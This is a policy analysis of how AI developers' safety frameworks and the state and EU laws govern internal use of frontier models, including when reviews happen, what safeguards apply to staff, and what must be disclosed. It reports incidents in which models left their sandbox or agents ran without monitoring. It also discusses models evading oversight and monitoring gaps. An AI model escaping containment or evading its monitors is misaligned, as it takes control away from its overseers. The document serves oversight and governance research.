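Anthropic and OpenAI each have a document written to comply with the law alongside an older, voluntary policy. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control over AI models. Anthropic kept its older policy as a statement of what it considers best practice. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of existential threats and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents.

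OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after California's requirement to publish a framework took effect. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the statute. A company can drop a promise in a separate voluntary policy without breaching that duty, although California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to either document.

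METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Twenty companies had promised to publish one under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### What leads to a review of internal use

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not define extensive use in their frameworks, and each has chosen a different trigger for this review.

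OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI does not specify which cases. This is narrower than the topic in the statute because it does not obviously include misuse by employees.

When OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that someone approves internal use, but the framework does not identify that person or require staff to wait for the decision. OpenAI commits to documenting why the risk is acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations. In a 2025 account of the group's role before deployment, OpenAI wrote that the group assesses the remaining risk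 and advises the company's leadership, which then decides.

OpenAI may also run lighter tests "from time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Its examples do not include giving a new model to the whole workforce. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", and that it remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

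Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a clearer rule on timing. The rule applies to "high-risk internal deployments", which are uses by Google employees, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research, that could enable a severe threat. If the model has reached one of the framework's thresholds for misalignment or automated research, such a deployment can begin only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. At the higher thresholds, the reviewers must also have a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

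The lowest of these thresholds concerns stealth. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

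However, the review happens only if someone has established that the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment of capabilities only before a model's first external deployment. It also runs quicker checks for large gains in ability after rounds of later-stage training, and describes its whole process as running "as appropriate" throughout development. A research team could still start using a new model before anyone had compared it with the thresholds. The framework also does not name the governance function. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds but called the governance section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgement.

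Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic treats any model it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as meeting this threshold. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

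The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its finding, which may be well after staff start using the model. Suppose staff received a model on 1 May and the company concluded on 20 May that the model's risks were significantly greater. The analysis would be due on 19 June, seven weeks after internal use began. Anthropic would have to explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looked reasonable.

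Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

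### Whether release safeguards also cover staff

Google DeepMind answers this question most directly. Its safety framework sets thresholds for misuse, such as a model giving substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, the company must show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". These safeguards include refusal training, monitoring, detection of attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, and user verification. Google employees could therefore use a version without any of them, including a helpful-only model, although the framework does not mention such models by name.

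Google DeepMind justifies the exemption by saying that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal effectively with insider misuse, so additional measures are not required "at this stage". That may be right for a small group of vetted researchers, but it is less convincing if thousands of people have access, and the framework does not disclose how many do. The exemption does not apply to the security of model weights. Version 3.1 recommends stronger protection against insiders who might steal or alter the weights of models at the main misuse thresholds.

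OpenAI's framework does not specify whether staff use the same filtered version as customers, and it does not mention helpful-only versions. Its safety measures take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", which would allow weaker filters on a model used only internally. Its most specific commitments concern security. OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and encrypts unreleased weights. It also runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which means they normally cannot send data out. The phrase "by default" allows for exceptions, but the framework does not list them. Less than two months after OpenAI published the framework, its models reached the open internet from a test environment.

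Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that a developer's internal tools may be "less restricted than product surfaces". It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require a policy on internal use, backed by controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

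Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system for itself. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy sets this as a goal for when AI can automate research, so it does not show that Anthropic already monitors all internal use.

The contractor failure described earlier is better evidence of actual practice, because it shows that Anthropic could run internal traffic without its biological-weapons filters. The Next Web adds that Anthropic found many vendors' screening too weak to stop people seeking such weapons. The case also exposes a weakness in Google DeepMind's argument for relying on background checks, which can replace filters only if everyone with access to the unfiltered model has passed one.

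The table compares the main published rules. Anthropic's column describes its voluntary policy.

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use covered | Models with significantly greater risks than those already analysed; always includes large-scale, fully autonomous research | "Some cases" where a model might circumvent oversight | High-risk uses of a model that has reached a threshold for misalignment or automated research |
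| Timing | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that the risks are greater | Not specified for internal use | Review before the use begins |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named; Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Monitoring | Plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI | Monitoring for unusual activity and of access to weights | Monitoring and escalation among possible safeguards; may add monitoring of reasoning |
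| "Extensive" use defined | No; fully autonomous research is the nearest equivalent | No | No; defines "high-risk" use by its purpose |
| Release safeguards apply to staff | No commitment; acknowledges less restricted internal tools | Not stated | Not required for misuse risks |

### What the law changed

Developers began publishing much of this material voluntarily. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), that version already required safety case reviews for large-scale internal rollouts once a model reached certain thresholds. Version 3.1 bases the requirement on whether the use is high-risk rather than on the scale of the rollout. A small team automating AI research would now need a review, while a company-wide rollout for routine office work might not. Google DeepMind's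 list of changes does not mention SB 53.

Anthropic also began reporting on internal risks before it had to. In October 2025, after the governor had signed SB 53 but before the law took effect, the company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it described as practice for obligations under its own policy. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that the assessment covered internal as well as external use.

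In February 2026, the company published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports support Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53, that the law would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed.

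The law's influence is easier to see at OpenAI. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capabilities was deployed. It required safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, only if the model reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. The 2026 framework added the passage on internal use, and its phrase "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms" closely follows the statute. SB 53 very probably prompted the passage, and that may also explain why it is so brief.

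Anthropic loosened some of its voluntary commitments. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its main security standards had to address. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that approach with company plans and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

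Two months earlier, when it announced its compliance framework, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Anthropic made the February change openly. But SB 53 protects only the commitments a developer puts in its statutory framework, and Anthropic had kept the Responsible Scaling Policy separate.

### OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

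The July incidents led OpenAI to revise its rules again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework and tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

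The 2025 framework already required safeguards during development at the "Critical" threshold, the one in eWeek's headline. The rewrite therefore came as that requirement was starting to matter for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's May framework already described restricted network access as the default, so the August changes suggest that the default was too weak or that some research systems did not follow it.

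*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is more precise than the May framework's promise of "internal monitoring for anomalous activity", because an investigator could disprove the newer statement by finding a single unmonitored run. Also in October, METR reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring had significant gaps in July.

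### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain much more about internal use than the frameworks do. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic explained that its system cards mainly assess what a model can do. The risk reports also examine safeguards and security controls, so that readers can weigh a model's abilities against the measures that contain them.

Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment test on Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than its earlier models, before giving it to staff widely in February. Six weeks after internal use began, the company announced the model and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which includes sections on usage patterns, training and the model's ability to keep secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development,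 with an average fourfold gain in productivity. Those facts show how much the company relied on the model but not which safeguards applied to it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review process before internal deployment. Its main analysis covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic argues that these models probably lack a strong ability to act covertly, that harm from the misalignment it knows about should be low, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that its controls would probably limit much of the harm if some of these claims were wrong. For the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use.

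An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use. Automated systems review activity after it happens, including during training and evaluations, and Anthropic has tested how well these systems work. Other measures can stop an action before it does damage: security around model weights, sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that block some behaviour in internal deployments. Anthropic also lists important limitations of these measures.

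According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained and evaluated without planning to release. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was already using Model 2 heavily, which makes the model sound more important than Anthropic's description does.

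Anthropic also disclosed failures in the August report. In one, listed by Mowshowitz, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish this unless it belonged in the transparency report for a released model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes improvements to the company's containment and monitoring systems after its own incidents.

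Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may change the safeguards described in a Risk Report, but it must track and report noteworthy departures from the description, usually in a later report. It may also redact dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public version. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and could object if the public one were misleading.

The reports can also leave out basic numbers. US Representative Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question (Casar, 2026).

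### What outsiders with access found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) directly compares internal use of models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses the risk of AI agents inside these companies operating outside the companies' control. METR called the exercise a pilot and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

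METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have often accepted the overall conclusion while criticising the evidence. Anthropic's February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

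Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If they are right, the case for safety will weaken as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard it has described.

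Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public version of the report can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is without containing a false statement. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

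Charnock and colleagues report that in an earlier test, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their reasoning. This goes beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy, which does not require an external review of every Risk Report. The policy requires a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the public report omits information a reader would need to judge the risk and Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

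METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and reveal where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

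## Which facts about internal safeguards do the laws leave unstated?

The laws do not require a developer to tell the public which models its staff use, which safeguards those models lack or how well the remaining safeguards work. State agencies may learn some of this in confidence, but only if the developer's own risk assessments cover it. The EU Code requires far more detail, but the developer gives it only to the AI Office, usually when releasing the model.

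### One model, followed from training to release

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in January 2027. In February, it gives its staff a helpful-only version. In April, it connects that version to the code that trains its models, and in August it releases a version with full safeguards in the United States and the EU. The company has offices in California, New York and Dublin. It has signed the Code, published a framework and arranged to send the states internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. By then, all the California and New York rules will apply, as will Illinois's requirement for internal-use summaries.

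| Event | The public | State agencies | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training ends | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing new; it should already have a notification and the framework |
| February: staff get the helpful-only version | Nothing | A summary at the end of March, if the developer assessed the risk | Nothing, on the usual view of the AI Act |
| April: the model gets access to training code | Nothing | A summary at the end of June, if the developer made a new assessment | Nothing, on the usual view |
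| August: public release | A transparency report summarising risk assessments of the model and their results | Nothing extra because of the release | A Model Report covering past use, the versions in use and their safeguards |

The AI Office starts with the most information. The developer had to notify the Commission once it knew the model would pass the EU's computing threshold, probably months before January. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer then had four weeks to approve its framework. The states receive no such notice. The disclosure statements required by the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and by Illinois's act must identify the company and its owners, but need not list its models.

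In February, the developer may have to review its safeguards, because its framework must describe how it reviews them before extensive internal use. It does not have to announce the review or the new model. If it assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, the states receive a summary at the end of March. A fair summary would mention the missing refusal training if the assessment covered it, but the acts do not require the assessment to cover it.

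The April change is probably the most dangerous of the year. A model that can edit training code could weaken the safeguards of its successor, and a helpful-only version would also do this if a malicious employee asked. Yet under the state laws, new access does not itself require disclosure. The laws link the review of safeguards to "the decision" to use a model extensively, so a developer that made this decision in February could argue that it made no new one in April. If it did not assess the safeguards again, it would have no new assessment to report in June.

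Under the Code, either change could prompt quick tests, depending on the trigger points in the developer's framework, but the AI Office would have to request the results.

In August, the public learns that the model exists. The transparency report must give the model's intended uses, any general restrictions, and a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, probably including the one from February. None of these requirements would oblige the developer to disclose that staff had spent six months using a version trained not to refuse any request. Readers might assume that the safeguards in the report had applied to everyone all along. The ban on misleading statements would help only if the report had implied this.

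The Model Report is more informative. The developer must describe how the model "has been used", which covers the work on training code. But the developer must describe differences in safeguards only for versions that are in use or on the market at the time, or soon will be. If the developer withdrew the helpful-only version in July, it could arguably describe six months of programming work without disclosing that the version used had no refusal training.

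All this assumes that the model reaches the EU market in August. If use by the Dublin staff already counts as reaching the market, as some researchers argue, the Model Report was due in February. The April connection might then have required an update, since the Code gives access to additional tools as one example of a reason to update.

### If the developer never releases the model

Suppose the developer decides in August to keep the model for its own research. The states would have received the same summaries in March and June, and would keep receiving them whenever there was an assessment to summarise. The public would never get a transparency report. The published framework could remain unchanged since January, because it describes the developer's methods and does not have to name its models. Unless the model became part of a later release, no state law would require the developer to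 tell the public that it existed.

If the AI Act covers internal use, the AI Office receives a full Model Report in February. If it does not, the office receives no Model Report, and the developer could argue that it never owed a notification either. The dispute about the Act's scope may therefore determine whether the office learns anything about this unreleased model, whereas for a released model it affects only how soon the office learns about internal use.

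Reports on the company's other models might provide some clues about its unreleased model. Each Model Report must describe any plan to use other AI models in development. It must also describe, at a high level, how "more advanced models" may differ from current ones in their capabilities and tendencies, and any new safeguards planned for them. But the developer would not have to name its unreleased model or list the safeguards it had removed.

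The developer would have to disclose more if the in-house model were a further-trained version of one already on sale, because the Model Report must cover every version in use. The state laws have no equivalent rule.

### Fifteen proposed disclosures, checked against the rules

Charnock and colleagues list 15 facts that developers should disclose about models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research. The table compares their list with the legal texts. A fact counts as compelled only if a developer would break the rule by leaving it out. "Public, in general terms" means that the developer must describe its approach in its framework, but not the details for any particular model. The column on the Code assumes that the model, or another version of it, is on the EU market.

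| Category | Fact about models in internal use | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How they relate to the public models | Not compelled | In confidence |
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of automated AI research | Not compelled | In confidence, if the developer ran relevant tests |
| Capabilities | Their share of the computing power spent on running models internally | Not compelled | Not compelled |
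| Capabilities | How their abilities differ from those of public models | Not compelled | In confidence |
| Usage | Kinds of task | Not compelled | In confidence |
| Usage | How long they work without human direction | Not compelled | Not compelled |
| Usage | Share of changes to training systems that human experts review, and how | Not compelled | Not compelled |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place | Public, in general terms | In confidence |
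| Safety mitigations | How the developer stress-tested them | Not compelled | In confidence |
| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easy the model is to monitor | Not compelled | In confidence, if the developer ran relevant tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses | Not compelled | In confidence, if the ban serves as a safeguard |
| Governance | Internal rules and reporting channels for staff | Public, in general terms | In confidence, in general terms |
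| Governance | Behaviour the developer monitors, and its planned responses | Public, in general terms | In confidence |
| Governance | How the developer reviews and updates its practices | Public, in general terms | In confidence |
| Governance | Who has access | Not compelled | Access limits in confidence; staff numbers not compelled |

The state laws require four of the 15 disclosures, all of them public and general. They require no confidential disclosure of any of the 15, because they do not specify what an internal-use summary must contain. The Code requires signatories to disclose 12 of the 15, at least in part, to the AI Office. Signatories must also publish high-level descriptions of their safeguards, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

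The Code requires signatories to describe the model versions in use and how their safeguards differ. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, which is a fair description of SB 53 but understates the Code's requirements.

Several entries are hard to judge. Charnock and colleagues read the state laws as requiring disclosures about internal safeguards, which is broadly true. But because one framework covers all of a company's models, a developer could list monitoring and access limits as its usual methods without revealing that a particular model ran without monitoring. New York's requirement to describe these topics "in detail" will make such an omission harder to defend.

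The entry on monitored behaviour is based on two framework topics in the state laws: how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles models that circumvent oversight. For the Code, Charnock and colleagues infer that this information would probably reach the AI Office because signatories must report serious incidents. This inference is weak because an incident report describes an event that has already happened. The Model Report is a better basis because it must describe all safety mitigations, including monitoring.

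The state laws require a transparency report to include any "generally applicable restrictions" on use, but that phrase probably doesn't cover a rule that binds only the company's staff. The items listed alongside these restrictions, such as the release date and supported languages, describe a product for outsiders. For the same reason, the "intended uses" in the report are probably those of customers.

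The Code requires safeguards to be robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them, and the Model Report must explain how they meet this standard. A developer could hardly explain this without describing its stress tests. But the Code also lets developers take account of how they distribute a model, so a company might argue that a version for staff needs weaker safeguards and less evidence. A state framework must describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but the review need not include stress tests.

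The Code nearly covers autonomy too. A Model Report must describe the model's use and its "affordances", including its tools and permissions. But a developer could accurately write that engineers use the model as a coding agent with access to training code, without saying whether it works alone for five minutes or two days.

### Why the missing facts matter

Without a list of models in internal use, a state agency cannot tell whether a summary is complete. If a company used five frontier models internally and its summary discussed only three, the agency would have no record showing whether the other two were harmless or the company had never assessed them.

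New York and Illinois could fix this by requiring a list of models in their disclosure statements. Both acts require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency, which appears to let the agency require such a list. The lists might soon become outdated, because companies renew the statements every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if there is a material change or the model changes owners.

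A published safety result can be misleading when the developer does not disclose how the versions its staff use differ from the public one. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. That rate does not apply to a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply rather than refuse, and the public cannot find out how many people can use one.

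Test results matter because a safeguard can exist and still work badly. A developer could truthfully write in its framework that software monitors every internal agent, even if that software catches only one in ten attempts to evade it. No state law requires the developer to measure what share of attempts the software catches.

Publishing such results could show an intruder or a misaligned model where monitoring fails, which is a good argument against it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour and is generally safe to describe, from safeguards that catch violations, whose details can expose weaknesses. Their distinction supports keeping some test results from the public, but it does not justify letting developers omit them from confidential summaries.

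Charnock and colleagues judged that four of the disclosures on their list would offer large benefits with little burden on companies: the safeguards in place, the behaviour a developer monitors, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, and the share of changes to training systems that human experts review. The state laws require the first two in general terms, and the Code requires the first three.

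The share of AI agents' code changes that engineers review matters because an error or an act of sabotage in training code can carry over into later models. Suppose AI agents at each of two companies make 10,000 changes to training code in a month. Engineers check 9,000 at one company and 500 at the other. Both companies could write in their frameworks that experts review important changes. The percentage alone could also mislead, since an engineer can approve a change after a glance, so Charnock and colleagues also ask for the method of review. They accept that the figures may belong in a private report, because low figures could reveal gaps in oversight.

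### What follows from leaving "extensively" undefined

Kwon and Casper note that the threshold for "extensive" internal use, at which a developer reviews its safeguards, could depend on how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company integrates it with other systems, or how much the company relies on the results.

These measures can give different dates. Suppose in the example above, 40 researchers get the helpful-only version in February, the same 40 connect it to the training code in April, and 3,000 employees get it in June. Extensive use begins in June if judged by the number of users, and in April if judged by access to important systems. It might begin in February if the 40 researchers use the model all day. Two companies with identical rollouts could therefore review their safeguards four months apart, and both could plausibly claim to have complied.

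Developers also take some risk by leaving the term undefined. If a developer's framework commits it to a review before "extensive internal use" without defining the phrase, the attorney general could argue that the ordinary meaning applies and that the April connection met it. A developer can avoid that argument by defining extensive use as, say, more than 1,000 weekly users. The acts therefore give developers a reason to define the term but do not stop them from setting the threshold too high.

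Other undefined terms add to the uncertainty. A developer might class the February rollout as testing rather than internal use, and the April connection as less than extensive use. It might also decide that the resulting changes to its framework were not "material", so it had no duty to publish them within 30 days. Each reading is arguable, and together they would leave the developer with nothing to disclose before August.

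From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this process does not cover "internal use" or "extensively". New York's new office could define both terms, because it can make rules to implement the state's act. Its definitions would not bind developers in California, but a company with one framework for every state would probably apply them everywhere.

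### How well Kwon and Casper's three gaps fit the texts

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal use: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of independent information. They wrote before Illinois passed its act and the AI Office could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

They argue that the state laws don't make clear when development becomes regulated internal use, because they don't define "extensively." The ambiguity is real but limited, since the word appears only where the laws require developers' frameworks to cover reviewing safeguards. However much they use a model internally, developers must describe how they manage internal risks and send the state summaries of their assessments. Illinois could have defined the word in 2026, but its General Assembly copied California's wording.

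Scope is a bigger problem in the EU, where the Act may not apply to an in-house model at all. Kwon and Casper accept Pistillo's argument that it usually does apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow this possible gap in coverage, but mainly for internal use that is essential to a product or service.

Kwon and Casper illustrate fixed assessments with a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March, the system's abilities may have changed substantially, even though the developer judged each change too small to matter. They describe the state rules as combining quarterly summaries with triggers that companies define themselves.

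Under the statute, the company-defined triggers determine when a modified model needs a new transparency report, which is due only at release. Only the quarterly schedule applies to a system that stays in-house, and it covers only the assessments the developer has made. In Kwon and Casper's example, the state might receive a summary in March that accurately described the system as it was in January.

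Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. This means comparing the current system with the one in the report, so many small changes can count together. The requirement partly addresses the concern that a signatory could dismiss each small change as immaterial in isolation. The report must also set out the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail, which gives the AI Office a list to check against later events. The developer still judges whether those conditions have arisen, and neither requirement helps with a model that has no Model Report.

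California lets developers change the three-month interval between summaries without approval. New York and Illinois have since tightened the schedule. New York's act requires the new office to agree to any change, so the office could refuse a request to report once a year. Illinois's act is less clearly worded but seems to require its agency's agreement too. Neither act expressly lets the agency demand summaries more often than every three months, which is a long gap for a system that changes daily.

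The third gap is that regulators lack independent information. A regulator has to know that a system exists before it can ask the right questions about it, but often it can learn this only from the developer. California's act fits this description closely, since Cal OES has no register of developers or models and receives summaries without the evidence behind them. Kwon and Casper add that both California and New York let agencies pass reports to other parts of government. For internal-use summaries, however, only New York allows this.

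Later laws have narrowed this gap more than the other two. Kwon and Casper wrote that New York's disclosure statement at least identifies the companies concerned, and Illinois will require a disclosure statement from January 2027. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028. The published report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, subject to redactions.

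In the EU, the AI Office has been able to demand information since August 2026, and developers notify it of some models before release. In the example above, it could therefore ask in February how staff were using the new model, though only informally if its formal powers did not yet apply. Cal OES might not hear of the model until the end of March, and then only if the developer had assessed the risk.

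## Who can check these statements, and what happens if they are false?

A state attorney general can sue a large developer for making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but proving them false usually takes evidence from inside the company. California relies mainly on employees to provide that evidence. New York will add a regulator that can write rules, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53.

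### What the ban on false statements covers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

The ban should also cover a confidential summary sent to Cal OES, a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to published documents. But it applies only to statements, so a developer that never mentions its helpful-only model has made no false statement about it. A true statement can still mislead, for instance if a developer wrote that it monitors its internal AI agents while its largest research cluster ran outside the monitoring system.

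The exception for honest mistakes applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that software monitors every internal agent, but a configuration error has left one group unmonitored. If engineers had checked the coverage and found nothing wrong, the exception would probably apply. If an engineer had reported the gap a month earlier and the people drafting the statement never asked about coverage, the statement might have been made in good faith but not be reasonable.

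The good-faith exception covers only statements. All three acts separately penalise a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, even if it acted in good faith. If the developer in this example had promised in its framework to monitor every agent, it could avoid a penalty for its statement and still owe one for failing to monitor them all.

According to a California Legislature analysis, the final amendments to SB 53 added the exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

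### How much a violation can cost

In California, the penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York and Illinois set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Their attorneys general enforce these penalties, and neither act gives private parties a right to sue.

Only large frontier developers face these penalties. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would break the law if it lied about its internal safeguards, but it would face no penalty under any of the three acts.

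For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is at least 15 times as large.

The acts do not explain how to count violations, so the maximum penalty for a repeated failure could depend on whether a court counts each instance separately. Suppose a framework promises a monthly review of who can use a helpful-only model, and the developer skips ten reviews. If each missed review were a violation, the maximum would be $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine). If a court treated the missed reviews as one continuing violation, the maximum would be $1 million in any of the three states.

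| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Same group as California |
| Register of large developers | No | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |
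| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

### Which employees can report a false statement safely

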